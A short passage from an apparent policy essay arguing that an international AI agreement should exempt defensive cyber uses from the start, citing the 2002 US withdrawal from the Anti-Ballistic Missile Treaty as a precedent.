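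The agreement also has to allow defensive uses of AI. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against missiles from terrorists and rogue states. A government could make the same argument against an AI agreement that kept its cyber agency from using the newest models, so the text should exempt defenders from the beginning.
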